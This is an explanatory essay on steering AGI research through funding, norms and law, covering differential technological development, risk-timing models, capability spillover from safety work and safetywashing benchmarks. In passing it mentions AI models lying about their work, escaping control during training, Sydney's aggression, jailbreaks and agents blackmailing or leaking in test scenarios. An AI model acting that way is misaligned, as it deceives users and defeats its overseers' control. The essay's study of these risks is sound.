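# Steering AGI research through norms, funding and community choices

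## What steering AGI research means and who can do it

Steering AGI research means influencing what research people do towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), how fast they do it, and which results come first. AGI is AI that matches or exceeds skilled people across most intellectual work. Researchers, company managers, charitable funders and legislators all try to steer this research, many because they worry that AI systems will become very capable before anyone knows how to keep them safe. Some want less AGI research, while others want more research of a particular kind, or want scientists to solve certain problems before anyone builds certain machines.

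### What counts as AGI

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) traces the term "AGI" to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud, who had in mind systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed. Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, coined it independently in 2001 for a book by Ben Goertzel. Definitions have multiplied since. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, defines AGI as systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work". *Stop treating ‘AGI’ as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) cites press reports that OpenAI also has an agreement with Microsoft under which AGI is achieved when OpenAI's systems can generate at least $100 billion in profits.

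Researchers can also use methods from psychology to compare AI models with people. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) uses the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult as its standard, and scores AI models on the kinds of tests that psychologists give to people. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27 percent on that scale and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57 percent. It treats AGI as a family of related concepts with no single threshold. Burnell and colleagues propose comparing a system with a representative sample of adults who finished secondary school, across ten faculties that include memory, attention and social cognition.

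A system could pass one of these tests years before another, so a rule or grant that applies "before AGI" has no clear end date. California's law on advanced models, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), uses a threshold that is easier to measure, based on compute. Compute means the chips and running time that developers use to train models, run experiments and serve customers. The law defines a "frontier model" as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, including later fine-tuning. A single chip doing a thousand trillion operations a second would need about 3,000 years to do that many. A "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained such a model or has started to.

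People also use "frontier developer" more loosely, to mean a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, that trains the most capable AI models. This meaning will diverge from the legal one as chips get cheaper and companies well behind the leaders cross the law's fixed computing threshold. The California law therefore requires a yearly review of its definitions from January 2027.

### Capability research and safety research

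Capability research makes AI systems able to do more. For example, OpenAI researchers trained language models to reason through a problem in many intermediate steps before answering, and the first public result was the model o1. Mark Chen, the company's chief research officer, recalls in the interview *OpenAI's Research Playbook* (2026) that colleagues asked why they should bother with this work when the existing training methods worked.

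Safety research makes AI systems less likely to cause serious harm at a given level of capability. One example is a test that shows whether a model lies to its users about the work it has done. Without making the model more capable, the test lets the developer learn about its propensities, which is Burnell and colleagues' term for what a system tends to do, as distinct from what it can do.

Much safety research concerns alignment, which means getting an AI system to pursue the goals its developers or users intend. This does not cover all of safety, because a perfectly obedient model will also obey a user who means harm. Korinek and Balwit, in the *Oxford Handbook of AI Governance*, therefore distinguish direct alignment, with the goals of whoever operates the system, from social alignment, which also considers the system's effects on everyone else. Better engineering can help with direct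 alignment, but social alignment involves conflicts between individual and group goals. To address those conflicts, they look to governance, both to enforce existing norms on developers and operators and to design new norms for AI systems themselves.

Some projects are both capability research and safety research. After a language model has learned from a large body of text, developers train it further to follow instructions, a step called post-training. In one common method, people compare pairs of answers and the training pushes the model towards the kind they prefer. The model then does more of what its users intend, which is alignment, and also more of the work they will pay for. Chen lists "alignment and post-training" as a single item among the main areas of OpenAI's research, so the share of the company's research that counts as safety depends heavily on how the company classifies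 that item.

### Who chooses the research

Nobody directs AGI research as a whole. The people with a say in it each control a different resource.

Individual researchers control their own time and can propose a project, decline one, or leave. Jerry Tworek, who worked on OpenAI's reasoning models, left the company and said on the podcast Core Memory that high-risk, pioneering work had become hard to do there. Researchers can also speak in public, as signatories of open letters did in 2015 and 2026. Few people can do AGI research at the highest level, and companies compete hard for them. In an earlier interview, *How OpenAI Shapes Its Research And What's Next* (2025), Chen says that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta personally delivered soup to OpenAI staff he hoped to hire.

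Company managers control compute. In the 2025 interview, Chen said that he and a colleague rank about 300 projects in a spreadsheet every one to two months, for a research staff of about 500. The hardest decision is to tell a team that the company cannot fund its project for now. Staff can also infer the company's priorities from which projects get compute. By June 2026, Chen was describing a more directive system, in which each division's three to five big bets receive large blocks of compute and managers keep a pool to allocate as they see fit. A safety project in such a company needs to be one of the big bets or to have the support of a manager who still has compute to allocate.

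Grant-makers control money, which matters most to researchers outside AI companies. The Future of Life Institute's *Research for beneficial artificial intelligence* (2017) announced a round of grants for technical research on AI that does what people want it to do. Without forbidding other research, a call like that lets people afford to do this work when they might otherwise have chosen something else.

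Conferences and journals control prestige. A paper at a leading conference helps its authors find jobs and grants, and newcomers learn from reviewers' criteria what the field regards as good work. Conferences and journals have less influence when companies don't publish their results. *Scientists Need a Positive Vision for AI*, an essay on Schneier on Security, proposes extending this influence from papers to companies. It argues that scientists should develop ethical norms for AI research, then use and draw attention to the work of developers who follow them.

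Governments can require developers to get permission, although in the United States they have so far written little of that power into law. The California act requires frontier developers with annual revenues above $500 million to publish how they assess and limit catastrophic risks, but it does not require them to get approval before they train or release a model. A presidential order in June 2026 set up a voluntary 30-day review of new models and gave the government no authority to block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). The administration finalised a testing framework in August but had not published it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (2026) reported that in December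 six companies agreed with the White House to hire outside safety auditors by the end of the month. The agreement is nonbinding, according to a Semafor report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026).

In practice, arrangements without legal force may come close to requiring permission. The MONITOR Act, a Senate bill, would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) write in *The strongest AI bills yet* that the act would in effect formalise what the administration already does. They count three serious bills before Congress that would let the government block dangerous models.

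The power to block a release is limited, because a developer that cannot sell a model can still train the next one. Two proposals would regulate the research itself. The draft SAFE AI Act, one of the three bills, would let a federal agency require companies to keep within limits on how fast capabilities grow or on the inputs to development. The Ban Superintelligence Act goes further. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders proposed it in September, along with a new Department of Artificial Intelligence (Roll Call, *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders*, 2026). Companies would need the department's permission to work on "advanced" AI, and the department would decide what counts as advanced (Wilkins, *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models*, 2026). The worst offenders would face 20 years in prison.

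### Outside pressure and inner motives

Holding a resource does not guarantee a result, because researchers react to attempts to steer them. *On the promotion of safe and socially beneficial artificial intelligence* (Baum, 2017) focuses on this reaction and divides the available measures into extrinsic and intrinsic ones. Extrinsic measures act on researchers from outside, through constraints that require or forbid certain designs or incentives that reward or penalise them. The premise is that researchers would not choose beneficial designs unprompted, so these measures generally need some way to check compliance and punish non-compliance. Intrinsic measures try to influence what researchers want. Baum's examples include cultivating a norm (a shared expectation about how members of a profession should act), sending the message through people whom researchers respect, presenting beneficial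 designs in an appealing way, and stigmatising harmful ones.

Baum's main claim is that intrinsic factors can determine whether extrinsic measures succeed. A community's opinion of a rule determines how much its members comply voluntarily and how much the authorities must compel them. Baum observes that laws requiring dog owners to clean up after their dogs mostly work, although the police rarely enforce them. A ban on flag burning might lead to more flag burning, since burning a flag would become a way to protest the ban.

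Another reason to expect this in AI research is that outsiders have trouble checking what the research is for. A regulator can detect and count chips, but telling safety research from capability research is harder, as Gan (2026) points out in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*. A company could therefore meet a rule demanding more safety research by relabelling work it already does, and it is more likely to try this if it resents the rule than if its staff want the safety results.

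Baum's evidence is thin, though. He says he borrowed cases from other areas because hardly anyone had studied how to promote beneficial AI. The flag example is a prediction about a hypothetical amendment, and dog owners don't risk losing customers to a rival by cleaning up, as AI developers might by showing restraint. Chen's account of OpenAI offers some support from inside a frontier developer, since he attributes managers' ability to steer partly to the respect their own research has earned them. But in his main example, the reasoning programme, managers were asking researchers to make models more capable, so it doesn't show whether respected colleagues could as easily persuade a company to give something up.

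In *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, Baum (2018) proposed dividing the field by motive, into people who develop AI for intellectual reasons and people who develop it to benefit society. Baum favoured shifting norms towards benefiting society. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has likewise called on the field to change its goals.

### Speed, direction and order

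People who want to steer research may want to change its speed (how much people complete in a given time), its direction (what it is about) or the order in which results arrive. Discussions often confuse these aims.

Suppose a company has one team and two projects. One would produce an agent (an AI system that acts by itself) able to run a software business unsupervised for a week. The other would produce the test for lying described above. Each takes six months, and the manager has put the agent first. The table shows the month each result arrives if the manager changes only one thing.

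| Change to the plan | First result | Second result |
|---|---|---|
| None | Unattended agent, month 6 | Lying test, month 12 |
| Speed: the team works at half the pace | Unattended agent, month 12 | Lying test, month 24 |
| Direction: a coding assistant that waits for human approval replaces the agent | Coding assistant, month 6 | Lying test, month 12 |
| Order: the projects swap places | Lying test, month 6 | Unattended agent, month 12 |

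Halving the speed of both projects gives everyone outside the company six more months to prepare for the agent, but the safety test still comes after the agent, and the gap between them grows from six months to twelve. If the team swaps the projects instead, the test is ready before the agent. Both projects still finish by the original date, but the agent arrives six months later than planned.

Real measures also differ in whether they target speed, direction or order. The SAFE AI Act's limits on capability growth target speed, and the Future of Life Institute's grants target direction. A requirement to pass a safety evaluation before release targets order. So does differential technological development, which means speeding up protective technologies and slowing dangerous ones so that protection arrives first. Managers make the distinction too. In *OpenAI's Research Playbook*, Chen speaks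 separately of the "sequencing" of projects and their "relative resourcing".

In practice, changing one of these often changes another, and whether it does can depend on who gives up the resources. Gan, an economist, models a company that divides its compute between capability research, safety research and customers. In his reference case, a conditional scenario, they receive 50, 5 and 45 percent of the compute, and the pace of capability research rises with the square root of its compute. If the company moved half of the capability share to safety research, this change of direction would slow capability research to about 71 percent of the pace it would otherwise have had at the same date and level of capability. If the compute came from customers instead, every new capability would still arrive on its original date, but customers would lose some services.

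### The question and two simple answers

One simple view is that safety research always slows capability research, because both need the same scarce chips and skilled people. Time spent on a test for lying can't go into building a stronger model. If this view is right, every gain in safety requires either someone willing to fall behind or a rule that slows everyone down together.

The opposite answer is that safety work always advances capabilities. Post-training suggests that models that do what people intend are more useful and sell better. On this view, money for safety ends up funding capability progress whatever the donor intended, and may hasten the danger the donor hoped to reduce.

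Both answers contain the word "always", so one clear counterexample would disprove either. It will be harder to establish how often each effect occurs and how large it is, partly because the same project can have both effects. For example, it can use chips this month that would otherwise go to capability research, then lead to a better model next year.

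## Why the order of discoveries could matter

A government that cannot stop a dangerous technology may still be able to develop protection against it first. This is the idea behind differential technological development, a term the philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced in *Existential Risks* (2002), a survey of the ways humanity could die out or permanently lose its prospects. His examples came mainly from nanotechnology and biological weapons, but the same argument supports putting AI safety research ahead of capability research.

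### Bostrom's argument

Bostrom starts by arguing that, in a world of many independent states and limited surveillance, a ban probably cannot stop people from developing a feasible technology with large commercial potential. How much harm a violation does depends on the technology. A partly enforced ban on ozone-destroying chemicals may be good enough, but a single release of a destructive self-replicating machine could be fatal.

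Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* adds the technological completion conjecture, which holds that unless scientific and technological effort effectively ceases, people will sooner or later obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. Scientists use a similar idea to defend their budgets when a policymaker proposes to cut a risky field, replying that somebody else, perhaps in another country, will do the work anyway. The forum post *Differential technological development*, which collects Bostrom's passages on the subject, includes his remark that almost nobody raises this objection to an increase in funding.

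The conjecture doesn't specify when technologies will arrive, and Bostrom's next premise is that people can change the timing. He argues that a technology's effects depend on when it arrives, who develops it and in what context, and that funding decisions influence all of these. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) attributes a similar view to the mathematician John von Neumann, who thought prohibition "contrary to the whole ethos of the industrial age" but apparently considered several years of differential development feasible. Similarly, according to Axios' *First look* (2026), researchers at the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, believe that people can't prevent superintelligence (AI much smarter than the best human minds in practically every field) but could delay it until 2040.

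The last premise is that some technologies reduce the danger from others. Bostrom concluded that the protective ones should come first. He wanted vaccines, antiviral drugs and sensors before new biological weapons, and defences against nanotechnology before many independent powers could attack with it.

Suppose a dangerous technology arrives in year 5, the protection against it arrives in year 8, and each year without protection carries a 2 percent risk of catastrophe. The total risk over the three-year gap is about 6 percent. Delaying the technology or speeding up the protection by three years would close the gap, but only the second option leaves the technology on schedule. In AI, speeding up safety research in this way would produce safety measures before the dangerous capabilities arrive without slowing capability research, provided that the extra safety work neither takes resources from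 capability research nor speeds it up.

The premise about bans is the easiest to dispute. In *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, Nielsen (2024) compares bans to the locks on a house, which won't stop a determined burglar but are still worth having. He also suggests that public opposition stopped or long delayed certain nuclear technologies by making them expensive, without any direct legal ban. If he is right, Bostrom gave up on prohibition too early. But Bostrom's conclusion still holds, because an imperfect ban is one way to slow a dangerous technology while others work on the protection.

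### Variants of the idea

In the early 2010s, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon extended the principle from technologies to ideas. They argued that scientific and philosophical work on making AI safe should stay ahead of work on making it capable, and called this differential intellectual progress. The extension matters for alignment because a result there may be a proof or a clearer definition of the problem rather than a technology. In 2023 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposed defensive acceleration, which means building quickly but favouring technologies that make defence easier than attack and do not concentrate power in a central authority.

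Jonas Sandbrink and four co-authors sorted technologies by how they affect one another's risks:

- **Risk-increasing technologies** create or enlarge a danger. An AI agent that can break into computer networks unaided is one.
- **Safety technologies** make a risky technology itself less dangerous, as a training method does if it stops that agent from attacking systems without permission.
- **Defensive technologies** leave the risky technology as it is and limit the harm it can do. A program that finds and repairs flaws in hospital software before an attacker can use them would belong here.
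- **Substitute technologies** provide similar benefits with less risk. A laboratory might use a narrow model that only predicts the shapes of proteins, for example, where it would otherwise have used a general agent.

The last category gives a developer something to build instead of the risky system, so commercial demand can support it. Forethought, a research organisation, has proposed choosing among AI capabilities in a similar way.

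### State risk and step risk

Whether delay helps depends on where the danger comes from. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom distinguished state risk, which grows with the time spent at a level of technology, from step risk, which comes from each advance to a new level. Toby Ord calls step risk "transition risk", as *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* notes. Gan applies the distinction to AI in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026). Running a model carries state risk because the longer developers run it, the more chances it has to act against their intentions. Training a stronger model whose properties nobody yet knows carries step risk, which depends on how far capability advances, regardless of how quickly.

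Slower development spreads the same steps over more months, which adds state risk, the risk that accumulates while existing models run. A complete pause suspends step risk, the risk from each new advance, but state risk continues to accumulate. Delay can lower total risk only if people use the time to make the existing models or the next step safer.

Suppose a developer could build a much stronger system today, with a 20 percent chance of catastrophe. If the step succeeds, the new system removes the dangers the world faced before. The developer could instead wait a year while safety researchers reduce the step risk. During that year the world faces a hazard, which is the monthly chance of a catastrophe given that none has happened yet. The figures below are invented.

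| Choice | Hazard while waiting | Step risk when taken | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build now | None | 20% | 20% |
| Wait; safety research goes well | 0.5% a month | 10% | 15.3% |
| Wait; safety research goes slowly | 0.5% a month | 18% | 22.8% |
| Wait in a more dangerous world | 1.5% a month | 10% | 24.9% |

In the second row, the world has a 94.2 percent chance of surviving the year and then a 90 percent chance of surviving the step, for a combined chance of 84.7 percent. That is better than the 80 percent chance from building at once. The last two rows show that waiting can also be worse than building at once, either because researchers learn too little or because the waiting itself is dangerous.

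Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, credits a 2021 model by Binder with the general rule that, in such cases, the best time to go ahead is when the proportional rate of safety improvement has fallen to the background hazard rate. In the second row, the chance of a safe step rises from 80 to 90 percent in a year, or by about 1 percent a month, which is twice the hazard rate, so waiting is better. With slow safety research, the chance rises by only 0.2 percent a month, which is less than the hazard rate.

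People who accept this arithmetic can still disagree about what to count in the hazard. According to the reading-group post *Superintelligence 27*, Bostrom judged in 2014 that the state risks of the world before advanced AI were low compared with the step risk from AI. That judgement favours delay. In his 2026 paper he counts only the interests of people now alive, and treats their deaths from disease and ageing as a harm of waiting. If average remaining life is 40 years, the background hazard for each person is 2.5 percent a year. Bostrom supposes that a successful superintelligence would extend remaining life to 1,400 years. On life expectancy alone, launching it at once would then be better than never launching it, as long as the chance of killing everyone was below about 97 percent.

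If safety improves over time, waiting is often the best choice in the model, though typically for less than ten years. The model leaves out future generations, and including them could justify a much longer wait. In *full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström calls the accelerationist position he finds in the paper "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

### When faster progress lowers the total risk

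The example above has a single step. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, consider the whole future path of technology. In their simplest model, the hazard δ depends only on the level of technology A, so all risk is state risk. Writing Ȧ for the speed at which technology advances, they add up the risk over all levels:

cumulative risk = ∫ δ(A) × (1/Ȧ) dA

The factor 1/Ȧ is the time spent at each level. If progress through a dangerous range is twice as fast, the world spends half as long there and accumulates half the risk. This holds even if the acceleration makes the next few years more dangerous, because the world would otherwise have to pass through the same levels later.

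If the hazard never falls towards zero, a catastrophe will eventually happen, however fast technology advances. Stopping permanently at a level of technology that carries some hazard has the same result. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a shock that returns the world to 1924. The hazard may have been lower then, but people would have to live through the following century's nuclear standoffs again, and after enough repetitions one of those standoffs would presumably end in disaster.

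They also give a reason why the hazard might fall. As people grow richer, they value additional consumption less relative to their lives, so a sensible government will give up more consumption for safety. Risk then rises and later falls, like pollution in some countries as they grew richer. Faster growth brings the safer period forward, but the gain is modest in their worked example. An instant leap of ten years in all technology raises humanity's chance of long-term survival, initially about 65 percent, by 0.7 percentage points.

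In the forum thread *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a commenter on Aschenbrenner's earlier version asked why many of its graphs spanned hundreds of years when discussions of AI risk mostly concern the next 20 to 100. At 2 percent annual growth, incomes take 35 years to double. If AGI arrives much sooner than that, growing wealth will have little time to change safety policy, unless AI itself makes people rich far more quickly.

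The effect of speed on step risk is less clear. Trammell and Aschenbrenner model the hazard as proportional to the pace of progress raised to a power, ζ. If ζ is 1, doubling the pace doubles the hazard but halves its duration, so the total hazard stays the same. If ζ is 2, the hazard quadruples for half the time, so the total doubles. If ζ is one half, the total falls to about 71 percent of its original value. Good policy can widen the range of cases in which speed helps, particularly where one safety measure covers many experiments, as wastewater monitoring does for outbreaks from several laboratories. But good policy doesn't guarantee that speed helps, and nobody has measured ζ for AI research.

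Trammell and Aschenbrenner's December 2025 revision states that the growth rate that minimises risk is typically positive and "may easily be high". That rate may still be lower than the present one, so the business newsletter 2PM goes too far in *Strategy* (2026) when it takes the result to mean that risk "is not eliminated by waiting. It is outrun." 2PM itself quotes a passage from the revision which says that faster growth raises step risk if the hazard climbs more than proportionally with the rate of experimentation.

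The results about state risk assume that all technologies speed up together, and the 2024 paper gives a counterexample for when they don't. In it, the power of dangerous technology grows as (1 + t)ᵏ, where t is time, while safety tools divide the hazard by (1 + t)² on a fixed schedule. With k at one half, cumulative risk is 2 and the chance of survival is e⁻², or about 14 percent. With k at 1 or more, cumulative risk grows without limit and the chance of survival falls to zero. Accelerating only the dangerous technology can therefore be disastrous even where accelerating everything would have been safe. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that supporting vaccines while discouraging the tools for engineering pathogens may well do more good than changing the speed of all research.

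### Telling protective technologies from dangerous ones

To act on this advice, a funder has to know which technologies are protective before anyone has built them. Nielsen doubts that people can reliably do this. He offers five cases in which well-informed people confidently disagree:

| Technology | Reason to call it protective | Reason to call it dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack | Deters other countries from attacking | Lets one country devastate another |
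| Missile shield | Stops incoming missiles | Its owner has less to fear from retaliation and may strike first |
| Brain-computer interface | May help people keep up with advanced AI | Companies or governments could use it to control people |
| Vaccines | Protect against disease | A state could withhold them from some groups, or protect its own side before using a biological weapon |
| Geoengineering | May limit climate change | Could disrupt the Indian monsoon and the food supply that depends on it |

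In 2002, Bostrom listed superintelligence among the technologies most worth promoting. He reasoned that people would have to face its dangers eventually, and that an early superintelligence could advise on policy and shorten the period between the first dangerous nanomachines and the defences against them. Nielsen replies that superintelligence would make things worse if it helped attackers more than defenders. He suspects that few people today would count work on it as differential technological development, and wonders whether people simply apply that label according to whichever danger is in the news, which in 2002 was nanotechnology. Still, he finds it plausible that superintelligence will be essential for building protections.

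Whether superintelligence belonged on the list of protective technologies depended on estimates of two risks. If nanotechnology is likely to destroy the world soon, a powerful AI that can defend against it is protective. But Bostrom estimated in 2014 that state risk was low and the step risk from AI was large, which makes rushing to build the same AI look reckless. A funder can't rely on a fixed list, because whether a technology counts as protective depends on the forecast.

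Nielsen doesn't abandon the idea. He regards some current work, such as flame-retardant building materials and aircraft safety engineering, as clearly protective. For less certain cases, he recommends that independent people with varied backgrounds regularly reassess them. In AI, a test that detects lying is easier to classify than post-training, which can advance both safety and capability. Funders could begin with the clearer cases. They can redirect later grants after a reassessment, but other researchers will still know the results they have already read.

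### Protections that need the real system

Some safety research may be impossible until the dangerous system it concerns exists. Researchers can't examine the inner workings of a model that nobody has trained, and a method that works on today's models may fail on models with a different design.

Bostrom's 2026 paper models this difficulty. Before AGI is available, researchers make moderate progress by studying weaker systems and theory. Once they have the real system, they get what he calls a "safety windfall": some weeks or months of very rapid progress, perhaps a year of fast progress, and then diminishing returns. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is to reach AGI quickly, sometimes sooner than developers otherwise would, and then pause for months or a few years before full deployment. This plan still puts safety before deployment, but not before the capability itself. He also models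 repeated safety tests, which shorten the pause if the system keeps passing and lengthen it if it fails. These tests help only if the people in charge act on the results.

The plan relies on researchers being able to study the system safely before its release. If a model can escape control during training or internal testing, part of the step risk arises before the pause begins. Bostrom stressed in a 2002 paper that trial and error is useless against a catastrophe that leaves nobody to learn from it. Gan makes the related point that later safety research may be more productive but does nothing about earlier hazards.

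Nielsen accepts that companies may need better systems to make progress on alignment, but he has a different worry, that building them also spreads capable systems whose owners have not aligned them. Even if one company aligns its own model, a rival's may remain unaligned.

How much work has to wait is an empirical question. Gan cites Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who argues that current models already make safety research far more productive than it was a few years ago. If so, each new generation of models provides part of the windfall early, and some protections can be ready before AGI. Gan treats this claim as a reason for optimism but notes that nobody has measured how much safety research reduces the hazard.

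### Commercial pressure on the order

Market incentives can also disrupt a preferred order of discoveries. Investors fund what customers want, and a developer may believe that refusing to build a dangerous system would change nothing. Bostrom illustrates this reasoning with a technology that brings its inventor a small benefit but does greater harm to everyone. If someone else will build it anyway, even a fairly altruistic person may decide to build it and take the benefit.

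Nielsen replies that markets sometimes provide safety very well. The de Havilland Comet, the first commercial jet airliner, crashed three times in its first year. The aircraft never recovered commercially, and other manufacturers quickly learned to build safer jets. The danger was obvious and fell on the customers, who could choose another airline. Markets do much worse when the harm falls on third parties, takes decades to appear or is hard to measure. AI companies therefore have a stronger commercial reason to fix a model that annoys its users than to reduce a risk that their customers share with everyone else.

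Societies dealt with harms of the second kind, such as acid rain and damage to the ozone layer, largely through measures outside the market. Grants can be one such measure for AI, because they can pay for protections that no customer will buy. They don't require anyone to hold back a profitable product, so they are the part of Bostrom's strategy least exposed to commercial pressure.

Slowing the dangerous technology is harder, but it may be more feasible for AI than Bostrom's original argument implies. He limited his pessimism about bans to technologies that don't depend on rare materials or large manufacturing plants. Training the most capable AI models requires many advanced chips, and nearly all the machines that print them come from one Dutch company, ASML. The United States pressed for limits on ASML's sales to China in 2018, and similar restrictions were still in force in 2024. People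 in the industry told Nielsen that ASML's lead is surprisingly hard to copy, and he thinks a rival might need well over a decade to catch up. But chip controls will not hold back a given capability for that long, because small teams with limited resources can often outperform a frontier system a few years after its release.

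## How safety research can speed up capability research

Funders who pay for safety research hope that safeguards will be ready before AI systems become dangerous. Research that also makes AI systems more capable partly defeats that purpose. Capability spillover is the amount by which a piece of safety research also advances capabilities. Most available measurements are of something slightly different, so the size of the spillover remains in dispute even for the best-known cases.

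### From a safety result to a stronger model

Safety research speeds up capability research most directly by increasing developers' revenue. The main example is training on human feedback, the form of post-training in which people compare pairs of answers. A second model learns to predict which answer people will prefer, and the developer adjusts the language model until it scores well on those predictions. The language model then follows instructions better and says fewer offensive things, so more customers pay for it. The developer spends this revenue, and the investment it attracts, on chips and staff for the next model.

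Interpretability research, which tries to work out what happens inside a model, can also speed up capability research. Suppose a researcher looking for signs of deception discovers that many of a model's internal components duplicate one another. The safety team then has fewer places to search, but an engineer who reads the paper can also build a better model with the same compute. Attackers may benefit too, because knowing how a model detects a jailbreak (a prompt written to get round its safeguards) helps them write one it will miss. Kapelko (2026), in *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race*, notes that there is still no agreed criterion for telling which interpretability work favours safety.

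A safety team also helps a developer recruit staff and earn goodwill. Someone who would never join a reckless company may join one with a respected safety team, then end up helping to train its models. Work can earn goodwill just by being labelled as safety research. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) use the term for presenting capability gains as safety progress. They write that companies do this to look responsible, especially under public pressure, and that researchers do it to appeal to grant-makers.

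### The dispute over human feedback

Paul Christiano worked on human feedback at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 and defended that work in 2023, shortly after the launch of ChatGPT. He ultimately wanted to develop methods in which AI systems help people judge work they can't judge unaided. Those methods require a model to learn from expensive human judgements, so he wanted to get basic human feedback working first. He also expected researchers to learn more about its failures by building it than by theorising.

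Christiano thought the spillover was small. He argued that developers would have adopted human feedback anyway once it mattered commercially, and that until then they could have trained models to imitate good answers, which worked nearly as well. His "wild" guess was that his own work on human feedback and early language models had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent in those years and brought powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days.

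One critic replied that human feedback was almost the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, a 2020 model that had attracted far less attention. ChatGPT had set off a race between Google and Microsoft, and the critic estimated that it brought about $10 billion of extra investment in AI. Christiano gave more credit to the free, convenient chat window and to improvements in the underlying model that the public hadn't noticed.

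The disagreement narrowed when Christiano and the critic compared numbers. The critic put total AI investment in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, so $10 billion was an increase of 2 to 5 percent. Christiano estimated that the release of ChatGPT had brought AGI forward by one to four weeks. The critic estimated eight to sixteen weeks, partly because much of the new money would go directly into AGI research.

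They also looked for a natural experiment in Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, which had begun to behave aggressively towards users. An outside observer guessed that Microsoft had trained it without this kind of human feedback, and the critic concluded that the method made the difference between a viable product and an unviable one. Another participant answered that Microsoft had simply trained Sydney badly, since older models without human feedback didn't repeat themselves as it did. To settle the matter, they would have needed to compare the same model in the same chat window, trained with and without human feedback, and nobody in the exchange had that comparison.

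Christiano conceded that researchers could have waited, because most of the more ambitious methods he had hoped to build on human feedback did not work well on models of GPT-3's size. He had underestimated the model size they required by a factor of about a hundred. He also conceded that the bigger argument for harm was that safety-minded people had helped to train language models at all, which is the staffing route rather than the revenue route.

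### The capabilities correlation

Ren and colleagues asked a broader question: when a model scores well on a safety benchmark (a standard set of test questions), is it just a more capable model? They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks and rescaled each benchmark to have mean 0 and variance 1. This gave a table B with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. They then computed the table's first principal component, PC₁, which is the weighting of the benchmarks that spreads the models out most. It accounted for about 71 percent of the variation between the models. Each model's weighted total is its capability score:

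capability score of model i = (B · PC₁)ᵢ

capabilities correlation = rank correlation, across models, of capability score and safety score

A rank correlation compares only the order of the models, not the size of their scores. If there are no ties, it equals 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)), where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. If five models are in the same order on both lists except that the top two are swapped, the correlation is 0.9, or 90 percent. Ren and colleagues reversed scores where necessary so that higher always meant safer.

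| Benchmark | What a high score means | Capabilities correlation |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Gives good answers in conversation | 78.7% |
| Chatbot Arena | Gives answers that users prefer | 62.1% |
| CrowS-Pairs | Shows few social stereotypes | 28.5% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resists prompts that try to defeat its safeguards | −31.4% |
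| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| Biosecurity | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

For comparison, the capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 67.5 percent on average, and Ren and colleagues counted anything below 40 percent as low. By that standard, MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena, both common measures of alignment in 2024, were hard to distinguish from capability tests. About half of the safety benchmarks had this problem. More capable models tended to do worse on the benchmarks with negative correlations.

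The choice of metric can matter as much as the research topic. A model is well calibrated if, for example, it is right 70 percent of the time when it is 70 percent confident. The Brier score, a common measure of calibration, had a correlation of 95.5 percent with accuracy on a general knowledge test, while the root-mean-square calibration error had a correlation of only 20.1 percent. The Brier score adds to the calibration error a second term that shrinks as a model gets more answers right. A developer can therefore report a better Brier score for a new model that is no better calibrated than the old one.

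### Results on newer models

Later studies have found a similar mixture. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Rankings on tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour followed capability more closely than they followed other tests of the same concept. For privacy and unsafe behaviour, the correlation with capability was strongly negative. The findings held both for models released before October 2024 and for those released after.

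Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) studied AI agents in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, using up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025. Models with more knowledge completed more retail customer-service tasks (a correlation of +0.60) but were worse at avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios (−0.44). The negative correlation weakened to −0.16 when they included 40 models, and averaged −0.14 among models from the same developer. Models with similar knowledge also differed in safety between developers, so developers' choices probably affect safety a good deal.

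*HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), a test built around human rights, found that extra capability did little to help more recent models avoid harm. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.71 points higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on capability but 0.09 points lower on avoiding harm.

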